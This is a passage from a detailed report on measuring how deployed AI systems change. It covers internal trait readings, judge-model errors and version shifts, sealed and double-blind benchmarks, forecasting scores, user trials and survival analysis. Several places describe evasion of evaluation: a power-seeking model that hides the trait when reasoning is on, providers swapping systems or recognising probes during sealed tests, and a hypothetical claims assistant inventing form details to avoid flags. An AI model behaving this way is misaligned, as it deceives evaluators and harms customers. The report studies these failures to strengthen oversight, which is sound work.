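Kaplan also measured changes inside the models, using code published by Nghiem and colleagues. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The code finds the direction in which these numbers differ between replies that show a trait, such as power-seeking, and replies that don't. It then measures how far a retrained model's activations have moved in that direction.

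The power-seeking reading for Qwen rose steadily with the share of harmful answers. At 75% harmful, the reading had made 71% of its total rise, and the share of aligned answers with reasoning off had made 71% of its total fall. This copy would have passed a test of its answers with reasoning on. The readings' close match with the answers given without reasoning is not surprising, because Kaplan took the readings with reasoning off. They indicate what the model learned but don't predict what it will say after reasoning.

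An internal reading can also give a false alarm. When Kaplan trained Qwen on only correct advice, the model's power-seeking reading shifted by about twice the extra shift that harmful answers caused, but its answers did not become less aligned. On some traits, two training runs on the same data could differ by about 20% of the full shift. The readings are therefore useful mainly for comparing a model with a harmlessly trained copy, and only people with access to the model's internals can take them. Other evaluators can learn much of the same by testing the model with reasoning off, if the provider allows it.

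### Do a judge's errors cancel?

Kaplan argues that a judge need not be better than the model it scores, because any biases that stay the same before and after a change cancel in the comparison. This can be checked with a little algebra. Let *p* be the true share of bad answers, *s* the share of bad answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of good answers that it wrongly calls bad. The judge then reports

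*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If *s* and *f* are the same on both dates, the reported change is

(*s* − *f*)(*p*₂ − *p*₁).

The judge's errors therefore cancel completely only if nothing has changed. Otherwise they make the measured change smaller than the true one. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a judge catches 90% of one kind of answer and mislabels 5% of the other, so it reports 85% of the true difference. Kaplan's judge of medical advice caught 77% of answers known to be harmful and mislabelled none of the correct ones. If it was equally accurate on Qwen's answers, the highest rate it reported, 54%, corresponds to a true rate of about 70%.

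An unchanged judge can also have different error rates on two sets of answers. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, then followed up with either a neutral request to reconsider or a message expressing confidence in the model's knowledge. The confident message raised the share of invented claims by 9.3 percentage points according to an automatic scorer, but by 2.3 points according to each of two other language models that rated the same answers. The scorer had looked accurate overall, but the share of good answers it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt.

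Crayton compared prompts rather than dates, but an update that changes a model's style could have the same effect. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that one judge's *s* − *f* was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to a set of biology questions but only 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers to the same questions, where it was barely better than guessing. Correcting both models' scores on this test with the same error rates could produce a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Two versions of one model probably differ less than Qwen and Gemma do, but a tester can confirm this only by having people label some answers from each version.

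The argument also fails if the judge cannot detect the change, as Kaplan acknowledges. Suppose the insurer's judge recognises names and addresses as personal details but not claim numbers. If the assistant starts giving out other customers' claim numbers, its score will not change. Kaplan says the null test shows the cancellation directly, but a null test contains no change for the judge to miss. The tests using changes of known strength are better evidence, though only for the kinds of change the tester thought to create.

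If the model used as a judge is updated, a change in scores no longer shows that the system being judged has changed. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 current models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The share of 183 randomly chosen papers that Claude Opus 5.5 rated worth accepting was 52 percentage points lower than for Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier. In a smaller sample, running the same version twice changed the verdict on only one paper. A company that scored its product with Opus and switched from 4.6 to 5.5 could have mistaken the new judge's strictness for a sharp drop in the product's quality.

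A new version of a judge model may be stricter or more lenient than the old one, so a tester can't correct for an update by assuming that the new version is stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several models score the same research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each. A tester can correct for a uniform shift, but has to rescore the old answers if the new judge ranks them differently. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score is useless for the task. Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 trial calls on known examples to find out which of these problems a new judge has.

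Ongoing monitoring needs a way to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the product. Li's monitor does this with human-labelled examples. The product cannot affect their scores, so if the scores shift, the judge has changed. In a simulation with 200 examples, the monitor attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. With 50 examples, rescored a quarter as often, it attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60 runs, because false evidence that the product had worsened built up before the examples showed that the judge had changed.

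If the insurer kept January's answers, a simpler way to compare the two dates is to have December's judge score both sets. A difference between the scores cannot then be due to the judge's update, but people still need to read some of the answers to find out what the judge misses.

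## Sealed tests and what they can show

By December the provider may have trained on the insurer's January questions, so a fair second test needs questions that nobody could prepare for. In a sealed test, the questions stay hidden until the developer has frozen the system, and the system stays frozen until scoring is over so that the developer can't fix the faults the questions reveal.

### Evidence from older benchmarks

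GSM8k is a public set of school mathematics problems that developers have long used to compare models. In 2024 researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set designed to mirror it. Accuracy was up to 13% lower on GSM1k for models in the Phi and Mistral families, according to Cruz and Aji. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a larger gap in programming contests. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the website Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. The recent problems may have been harder, and twenty problems is a small sample, but a gap that wide is hard to explain without memorisation. All these models are old, so the figures do not show how large the effect is today.

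Choosing among many versions can inflate a score even if nobody has seen the questions. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes on their answers, developers could try out versions privately and publish only the best. One developer tried 27 variants this way. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies the developer as Meta and dates the testing to the months before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and chance moves each one's score by a typical 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest-scoring variant will land about 20 points above its true level on average. A sealed test avoids this if each developer must commit to one entry before the questions come out.

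### The LLM Olympiad from task collection to release

Cruz and Aji's protocol of March 2026 makes the rules public and keeps the content secret:

1. The organisers publish a syllabus with the input and output formats, time limits, scoring policy and definition of a frozen entry. An example in the proposal allows 12,000 characters per question and 30 seconds per answer.
2. They invite anyone to propose tasks that language models find difficult. Each proposal explains how to score the task, where its data come from and what mistakes its author expects. Under the simplest rule, task authors may not enter models.
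3. A small committee selects the tasks, checks them for overlap with existing material and looks for loopholes in the scoring. It then seals the questions and scoring code in an encrypted file and publishes a fingerprint of that file.
4. Developers freeze their entries. They either hand over a packaged model that the organisers can run, or name a version behind an endpoint and promise not to change it.
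5. The organisers run every entry with the same software and limits. If they find a scoring bug, they disclose it, fix it and rerun all the entries.
6. They publish the scores, then the questions and the code.

Sealing the questions before running any entry also restrains the organisers, who could otherwise pick tasks that favour a particular model.

Even the types of task stay secret, so a developer cannot concentrate on one, such as summarising contracts. An economic model by Truong and colleagues gives this approach some support. In the model, an evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting the results. Under certain conditions, those being evaluated then spread their effort more widely than under any fixed, published weighting.

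Cruz and Aji report no trial of their protocol. They concede that with only a handful of tasks, the ranking may depend on which abilities the committee happened to include. They recommend publishing a score for each task so that readers can see whether one or two tasks determined the ranking.

### Committing to questions without showing them

The fingerprint in step 3 is a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces an entirely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. A tester can use this to commit to a set of questions:

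1. Put the questions, answers and scoring rules in a file *m*.
2. Choose a random string *r* of 256 bits, called a salt.
3. Publish *c* = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means joining the two together.
4. After the test, publish *r* and *m*.
5. Anyone can now compute the hash of *r* ‖ *m* and compare it with *c*. If the tester has altered a question in the meantime, the two will differ.

The salt matters most when the file is short. Suppose *m* is only the answer key to ten questions with four options each. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible keys, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second. Without a salt, a developer could find the key that produces *c* before the exam. The salt prevents this because the developer would also have to guess *r*, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to try.

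The salt must stay secret until the test is over. Websites store salts next to hashed passwords. A salt stored this way stops attackers from using precomputed tables of hashes, but not from guessing a short password. The Olympiad's organisers would instead hash an encrypted file, so the secret encryption key replaces the salt. They should commit to the key as well, because with some common ciphers a dishonest organiser can prepare one file that decrypts to different contents under two keys.

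A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed, and the questions may still be bad. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) published a hash of 1,200 test questions on medical physics, such as how thick a treatment room's walls must be. After testing 12 models, Nusrat found that some of the shielding questions departed from the professional report they were based on or did not specify a factor. The four best models had only nine calculation answers marked wrong, and four of those nine had followed the report.

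A hash also can't show whether a test was fair or its questions stayed secret. It still matches if a committee member shows the questions to one developer. A tester could publish hashes of ten different question sets and later reveal only the set that gave a welcome result, so outsiders need to know how many hashes the tester has published.

### Keeping questions private during the test

If the developer runs the model, even sealed questions reach the developer's computers as plain text during the test, and the tester has to trust any promise not to keep them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, say this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on the fully private ones.

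One solution is for developers to send their models to whoever holds the test questions. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a blind testing programme called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations supply unpublished datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores (NIST, 2026). According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects both datasets and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret, but developers still have to trust NIST with their models.

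AITE began with three tests and results from a single model. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), 10,000 on variants in the human genome and 3,000 on recognising emergencies in images. None of the tests measures whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, and NIST warns against expecting similar results on new data or tasks. NIST has long experience of testing with hidden data. Truong and colleagues note that it used such data to compare face-recognition products in 2006, and that it often keeps the data secret even after a test.

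Permanent secrecy makes a test hard to criticise. Truong and colleagues recommend hiding the questions but publishing the design, meaning what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. Their example is the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose organisers keep the current questions secret but publish the specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

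MedPhysBench deals with leaks by making its questions replaceable. Ten programs write the questions by filling in a clinical scenario with new numbers each time and calculating the correct answer. A secret 32-byte key determines which numbers the test uses. Anyone can run the programs to produce practice questions, but producing the real test requires the key. If the test leaks, Nusrat can generate a new one with a different key.

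The key hides the numbers but not the kinds of question, so a developer can train on unlimited practice material. Nusrat found one way this could distort the results. Some questions show a colleague's worked calculation, which contains a planted error half the time. Calculations with an error are often shorter because the error removes some text. A rule based only on length would catch 38% of the errors and wrongly flag at most 2% of the correct calculations. A model trained on the public programs could learn this rule without learning any physics. Each test also exposes its questions to the model's provider, so a new key protects only the next test.

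### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners tried to hide the test questions from the developer and the model from the evaluators at the same time. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

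The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single graphics chip in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects like weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. In a separate test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore.

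Each side needs to know what software an enclave is running before sending it anything. In a procedure called attestation, the enclave hashes each layer of its software as it starts, and the chip signs the list of hashes with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Each side compares these hashes with those of the software it agreed to, and sends its material through an encrypted connection only if they match.

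Attestation does not help if the agreed software leaks the questions. Google's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for scoring it might both contain trade secrets, so both sides may want to keep some of it hidden. Under the design, each side can black out parts of its code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list. The list includes functions such as adding two arrays of numbers, and excludes any that could send data out. The enclave runs the code only after both sides approve it.

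AVERI never saw Gemini's weights. Google could see neither the prompts nor Gemini's replies, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software coordinating the test. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the replies in its test. MINT Research reports that it gave Google a confidential account of the results and that nobody published a safety score, so the public findings concern the method.

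Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. They report a computing overhead of under 5%, although this figure comes from earlier measurements by NVIDIA, the chip's manufacturer. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, so the 2026 pilot was the first to protect real secrets on both sides.

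The pilot did not fully achieve its design. Rewriting Google's software to use only open-source functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted that some of the code would go uninspected. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report.

The technical report supports a weaker claim than Isaac and colleagues' unqualified statement that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not conspire against them. In this pilot, the cloud company, Google, also owned the model and helped to verify the enclave. The pilot protected well against accidents, such as prompts ending up in a log that engineers later use for training, but AVERI still depended partly on Google's honesty to prevent deliberate copying.

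| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Can the developer see the questions? | What the public can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions sent to an API | The developer | Yes, as they arrive | Scores, and the design if the tester publishes it |
| LLM Olympiad, packaged models | The organisers | Only after the test | All questions and scoring code |
| NIST's AITE | NIST | No | Scores and test plans |
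| MedPhysBench | The model's provider | Yes, as they arrive | Scores, the question-writing programs and a hash |
| Double-blind pilot | An enclave in Google's cloud | No, if the enclave works as designed | The method, but no questions or scores |

### What the result covers

A sealed test measures only the version frozen for it, so it cannot show the effect of later updates. It may also cover only part of the deployed system, as in the pilot, where the enclave held Gemini's weights and the software that runs them. Bucknall and colleagues warn that developers may have a commercial reason to submit one version for testing and sell another, a substitution that a complete chain of custody would reveal.

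With a closed endpoint, outsiders cannot be sure that the system stayed the same during the test. The provider could update it, send hard questions to a stronger model or give it a search tool. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that a promised version number cannot rule this out, and they would list closed-endpoint entries separately from those the organisers run themselves. They also suggest asking some questions twice. An endpoint that converts 3/4 to 75% once and to 0.75% the next time is unstable, though an unchanged model can also occasionally make mistakes. An endpoint would still pass this check if the provider secretly gave it the same search tool every time.

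The organisers could also use the detection methods described earlier, taking a baseline on the day of the freeze and probing the system regularly until the last question. This would reveal many ordinary updates, but it would not catch a provider that recognises the probes.

### Comparing one sealed test with the next

Once the organisers publish a sealed test, developers can train on it, so it can't be reused. Sending the questions to a closed endpoint may also expose them to developers. Measuring change from year to year therefore requires several sealed versions of the test, which examiners call forms. If December's form is harder than January's, an unchanged system will appear to have got worse.

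Test makers can try to build equally difficult versions of a test. MLCommons designs AILuminate's public practice set and private official set to be statistically equivalent in how they cover and test the different hazards. It also holds prompts in reserve to replace old ones, but still expects the benchmark to degrade over time (MLCommons, 2026). A new key for MedPhysBench produces questions from the same programs, so difficulty should be about the same on average. Small differences in score would still be hard to interpret. When five models answered MedPhysBench's calculation questions again a day later, their scores were 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points lower, although the questions were identical.

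If the January snapshot still runs, the simplest solution is to give the December form to both versions. If the snapshot is no longer available, the tester can include some of the same questions in both forms and use them to estimate how much the two forms differ in difficulty. This is a simple case of what examiners call equating.

Suppose each form has 500 questions of its own and 100 that appear in both. Thirty AI systems take form A in January, and thirty newer ones take form B in December. Their average scores are:

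| Group | Form's own questions | Shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| January systems, form A | 60% | 50% |
| December systems, form B | 61% | 58% |

On the shared questions, the December group scored 8 points higher than the other group. If its lead would be the same on form A's own questions, it would have scored 60 + 8 = 68% on them. It scored 61% on form B's own questions, so under that assumption they are 7 points harder.

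The insurer's assistant scored 80% on form A's own questions in January and 79% on form B's in December. After the correction, its December score is equivalent to 79 + 7 = 86% on form A, so it improved by 6 points even though its uncorrected score fell by 1. The calculation assumes that the assistant improved as much on the shared questions as on the rest. This assumption may not hold if the shared questions cover only some subjects, or if scores are so close to 100% that they have little room to rise.

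Reusing questions makes the test less secure because the January test may have exposed them. Suppose some providers kept the shared questions and trained on them, and that this training explains 5 of the 8 points. The December group is then only 3 points better and would have scored 63% on form A, so form B is only 2 points harder. The assistant's corrected score should be 81%, an improvement of 1 point instead of 6. The leak adds 5 points to the corrected score of every system that takes form B, including those whose providers never saw the shared questions.

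The organisers also cannot publish all of form A after January, since that would reveal part of form B. They could commit to each question separately, with its own salt, and open only the 500 they will not reuse. Outsiders would then have to wait until after December to inspect the other 100.

Testers can limit the damage by using each set of shared questions for only two forms, and by discarding any shared question that has become much easier than the others. A well-designed enclave would help more, because questions that no provider has seen remain usable. Testers can also do without shared questions by keeping copies of several open-weight models and running both forms on them privately. Because those models do not change, any difference between their scores on the two forms, apart from chance, reflects a difference in difficulty. But a question that is hard for an old model may be trivial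 for a new one, so testers would need to add newer models from time to time.

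## Delayed tests and outcomes that take time

Testers who can't rely on keeping their questions secret can use questions whose answers nobody knew when the developer froze the system. They can write new questions after that date, or ask the system for predictions and score them once the events have happened. They can also follow the system's users for months. Writing new questions may take only days, but effects on people can take years to appear, and by then the provider may have replaced the system.

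### Questions written after the freeze

A model's training data end on a date called its training cutoff. GPT-4 did well on the Codeforces problems from before its cutoff and badly on later ones. A model that shows this pattern may have memorised the older problems, or the later ones may be harder.

A second model can help separate these explanations if its cutoff is earlier than both sets of questions. Suppose the insurer's model answers 80% of the older questions correctly and 65% of the newer ones, while the second model scores 60% and 55%. The second model was trained on neither set, so its 5-point drop is due to difficulty alone. If the added difficulty lowers both models' scores equally, the other 10 points of the first model's 15-point drop are probably due to memorisation.

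The freeze can come later than the training cutoff, because a provider can train a model further on recent questions until the day it freezes the system. A frozen model with a search tool can still look up newly published solutions, so testers have to block searches or run the test before solutions appear.

Companies that build forecasting systems also test them on past events. They give a system a snapshot of old data, ask about an event that has since happened, and repeat the question with different instructions, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This gives immediate results, but the model's training data may include the outcome, and the snapshot may contain a page edited after the event. Testing predictions about future events avoids both problems.

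### Predictions scored when events happen

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI systems on estimating the probabilities of future events. Software generates some of the questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices and records of armed conflict. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

The benchmark uses the Brier score. If *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

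(*f* − *o*)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The rule rewards honest probabilities. Suppose a system's best estimate of the chance of a storm is 70%. If it reports 70%, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it exaggerates and reports 100%, its expected score worsens to 0.30.

Squared probabilities are hard to interpret, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index:

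(1 − √(average Brier score)) × 100%.

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute first wrote that the index rewards honesty just as the Brier score does, but acknowledged the error after a reader objected. On the single storm question, a forecaster who honestly answers 70% has an expected index of 58%, but could raise it to 70% by exaggerating to 100%. The problem shrinks when the index averages many questions before taking the square root, and it doesn't affect the ranking of systems.

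When Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the index, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) scored 70.6% and the best AI systems scored 67.9%. Extending the trend suggested that AI would catch up in May 2027, give or take about a year. In July 2026, ten months before that date, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

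The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems, though it planned a new round for autumn 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, also questions whether the best systems forecast independently or build on other people's forecasts. Forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

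The FutureEval tournament avoids the problem of old human forecasts because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same months. Metaculus, the forecasting website that runs it, hid ten professionals' forecasts from the competing bots to prevent copying. In spring 2026, the best bots as a team scored 1.25 points below the professionals on 99 shared questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. A year earlier, they had been 20 points behind. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap had narrowed to 0.26 points by the summer, which is far too small to distinguish from chance.

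ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a system to its main leaderboard, because a reliable estimate needs about that many days of predictions. GPT-5 first took part on 31 August 2025 and was due to join the main leaderboard on 20 October, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). Systems appear on a preliminary leaderboard after about ten days, but it covers only the questions that software generated from data.

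A ranking after 50 days is also mainly evidence about short-range forecasts, and the range matters a great deal. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

### Following people for weeks or months

A forecasting test measures what a system can do, while a randomised trial can measure how using it affects people. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for 14 days for 306 randomly chosen participants and for one day for the other 319.

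Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ, so this is a small effect. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference was 0.16. A trial without this follow-up would have missed two other differences, which were not significant when the block ended. By the follow-up, the 14-day group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 standard deviations each.

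The follow-up result is less certain than the earlier one. Only 442 people answered the later survey. People had also dropped out unevenly during the trial. At the end of the block, 86% of the 14-day group completed the survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Everyone knew which group they were in, which can influence how people describe their feelings. The 14-day group also reported using AI less after the block ended, so the later difference may partly reflect that lower use.

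Other trials have given people a chatbot to talk to. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness. This is compatible with the findings of Zhao and colleagues, because their participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks and had already built it into their routines.

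### When outcomes arrive late

An evaluator can score a case only once its outcome, or label, is known. The evaluator must therefore estimate today's performance from finished cases, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

Suppose the insurer's assistant helped with 1,000 claims in October. By December, the insurer has decided 600 of them and rejected 30, or 5%. The other 400 are still in dispute, and the insurer will eventually reject 80 of them. The true rejection rate is 110 in 1,000, or 11%, more than double December's estimate.

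The insurer can make a fairer comparison by looking at claims of the same age. If 3% of all January claims had been rejected after two months, and the same is true of October claims, the first two months show no sign of a decline. The insurer needs dated records for this, because January's claims have all been decided by now and their current status would be misleading. Rao and colleagues note that tracking slow changes may require extra logging and longer observation.

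### Incomplete follow-up

Late harms are easy to underestimate when people join at different times. Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot at an even rate over a year, and 10% of users suffer some harm exactly nine months after joining. At the end of the year, only the 250 people who joined in the first three months have been observed for nine months. Of these, 25 have been harmed. Dividing 25 by all 1,000 users gives 2.5%, a quarter of the true rate.

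*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* explains that incident counts become rates only when evaluators define the exposure, meaning the opportunity for an incident to occur. For driverless cars, this could be miles driven. But choosing a measure of exposure isn't always enough. The 1,000 chatbot users have been observed for six months on average, or 6,000 user-months in total. That gives one harm per 240 user-months, which would suggest that about 4% of users are harmed within nine months. This is still far below 10%, because the calculation assumes that harm is equally likely in every month.

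Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, solves the problem by counting each person only for as long as someone has observed them. The Kaplan–Meier method, named after two statisticians, estimates the share of people still unharmed at time *t* as

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …,

with one factor for each time up to *t* at which harm occurred. Here *d* is the number of people harmed at that time, and *n* is the number who were still unharmed and under observation just before it.

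In the example there is one factor, 1 − 25/250 = 0.9, so the estimated harm is the correct 10%. The method is more useful when harm occurs at several times. Suppose some users are also harmed three months after joining:

| Months after joining | Unharmed users observed that long | Harmed at that time | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 750 | 30 | 4% |
| 9 | 240 | 24 | 10% |

The share of users still unharmed after nine months is 0.96 × 0.90 = 0.864, so 13.6% are harmed by then. Dividing all 54 harms by 1,000 would give only 5.4%. The evaluator could also get a fair estimate from the first 250 users alone, but that would discard the other 500 users' data on harm at three months.

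The method assumes that people who leave the study early face the same risk as those who stay. This may be wrong if harmed users are more likely to stop answering surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a study of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. Only 439 of them answered again about a year later. The researchers used a statistical correction for the missing people, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people leave.

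Those assumptions can change the estimate substantially. If 44 of the 439 had reported some harm, the rate among them would be 10%, but the rate among all 1,182 could be anywhere from 3.7% (if none of the missing people were harmed) to 67% (if all of them were).

### Early signals in place of late outcomes

Evaluators who can't wait a year may use a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for the late outcome. The insurer could count the claims its office flags as incomplete within a month and use that number to predict how many it will eventually reject.

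A surrogate is valid if the treatment affects the outcome only through it. Here the treatment is a new version of the assistant, so among claims with the same flag status, the chance of rejection must be the same for both versions. Correlation between flags and rejections is not enough, because the new version might also affect rejections in ways the flags don't capture.

One early signal rarely captures every route, so the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang proposed in 2019 to combine several in a surrogate index. The method has three steps:

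1. In older records that include the late outcome, estimate the average outcome for people with each combination of early signals and background characteristics.
2. In a new randomised experiment, measure the early signals and use the older records to predict each person's outcome.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the treated group.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in California. They found that they could have predicted the programme's effect on employment over nine years from employment in the first year and a half. The method requires a valid set of surrogates, and the relation between early signals and late outcomes must be the same in the old records and the new experiment.

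A new model version can break this relation. Suppose that in last year's records the insurer rejected 30% of flagged claims and 5% of the others. It now gives customers either the old or the new assistant at random. With the old one, the office flags 12% of claims, so the predicted rejection rate is

0.12 × 30% + 0.88 × 5% = 8%.

With the new one, the office flags only 4%, and the predicted rate falls to 6%. But suppose the new assistant avoids flags by filling gaps in the forms with invented details. The claims look complete, and investigators discover the inventions months later. If the insurer then rejects 12% of the unflagged claims, the true rate is

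0.04 × 30% + 0.96 × 12% = 12.7%.

The surrogate predicted an improvement of 2 percentage points, but the new version actually made the rate 4.7 points worse.

Users' first impressions can be a poor surrogate for the same reason. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activations of one Llama model to make several variants, steering some to build a relationship with the user and others to keep their distance. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one variant, with short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

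After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking variants as 11 percentage points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points. People who used the relationship-seeking variants also felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. A developer who chose a model by first impressions would have overestimated how much people would like it later and missed their growing attachment. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o were also an early signal.

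The early ratings of helpfulness did predict the later ones, since participants found the two kinds of variant about equally helpful throughout the month. Evaluators can't assume that this will hold for another model, so they need to follow some users of each new version for longer to check whether the early signals still predict the late outcome.

### Linking a late outcome to a version

If an outcome takes twelve months to appear and the provider replaces the system every six, the result applies to versions no longer in use. A customer who starts in January 2026 uses version A until July and version B until the following January, when the outcome is known and the provider introduces version C. The outcome reflects both A and B, and it may be weak evidence about C.

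Trials of commercial products have the same difficulty. Zhao and colleagues ran theirs between May and July 2026 and don't state which version of ChatGPT people had been using. Many had used it for much longer than the trial lasted, so their loneliness at the start could partly reflect versions that OpenAI had already retired. The trial can show an effect of giving up AI assistants in 2026, but not whether giving up a later version would have the same effect. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by running their own copies of an open-weight model, which nobody could update during the experiment.

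The simplest remedy is a version log. For each conversation, the provider records the date, the snapshot, the system prompt, and any other parts that have changed. Evaluators can then group outcomes by the version people used. But a log can't separate the effects of an update from those of other events around the same time. If version B arrives just before the autumn floods, rejected claims may rise because the claims are more complicated.

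Staggered release deals with this by giving the new version to randomly chosen groups on different dates. In October, for example, half of the insurer's customers might have version B while the rest still have A. Both groups face the same floods, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the update. But the comparison ends once everyone has B, so if the last group switches after three months, evaluators can't directly measure the effects of using B instead of A for a year.

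For slow outcomes, the provider therefore needs to keep a random group on the old version for the whole period. If harm affects 2% of people who use A and 3% of those who use B, detecting the difference takes about 3,800 people on each version, by the formula given earlier for comparing two rates. Participants should be new customers where possible, because people who used A for six months before switching to B may still show A's effects. The two groups also shouldn't share an assistant's memory, since notes from one version could then affect the other.

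An old version can be useful even if no customers are using it. Metaculus runs its own bots with the same prompt on many old and new models. In spring 2026, its bot built on OpenAI's o3, a model from the previous year, scored 8.5 points on average, and the one built on GPT-5.1 scored 11.3. The margins of error overlap, so the newer model may not be better. But both bots answered the same questions, so the difference can't be due to one bot getting harder questions. This method works for forecasts, which a model can make without affecting anyone. It doesn't work for effects on people, because those occur only if people use the old version.

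A provider that keeps an old version in service has to maintain two systems, and it can't fairly leave people on a version with a known security fault. If it fixes the fault, it changes the comparison. A year-long comparison of each version is impossible when updates are as frequent as Cursor's, one every five hours. Evaluators could instead compare customers who receive every update with a group that stays on one version, which would measure the combined effect of the updates.

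### Harm during the wait

Waiting gives rare events and slow effects time to occur, but in the meantime people are using a system whose late effects nobody knows.

In the chatbot example with a single harm at nine months, the first cases appear when 750 people have already joined. If the damage can no longer be prevented by then, about 75 of them will be harmed even if the provider shuts the service that day. If the provider lets people join until the end of the year, the number rises to 100.

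The later users add nothing to the year-end estimate, because none of them has been observed for nine months. If the provider had stopped accepting new users after the first 250, it would have had the same evidence about this harm at the end of the year, and 25 people would have been harmed instead of 100. A small first release therefore loses little information about slow effects if the first group is large enough to reveal them.

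Evaluators can also decide in advance which early signals would stop the release. A surrogate that is too weak to establish safety may still justify a pause, because a mistaken pause delays use by some months, which is less serious than the irreversible harm a mistaken approval may cause. If evaluators check the signals every week, they need a method that allows for repeated testing, such as the e-values described earlier.

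## Behaviour present at release that shows only later

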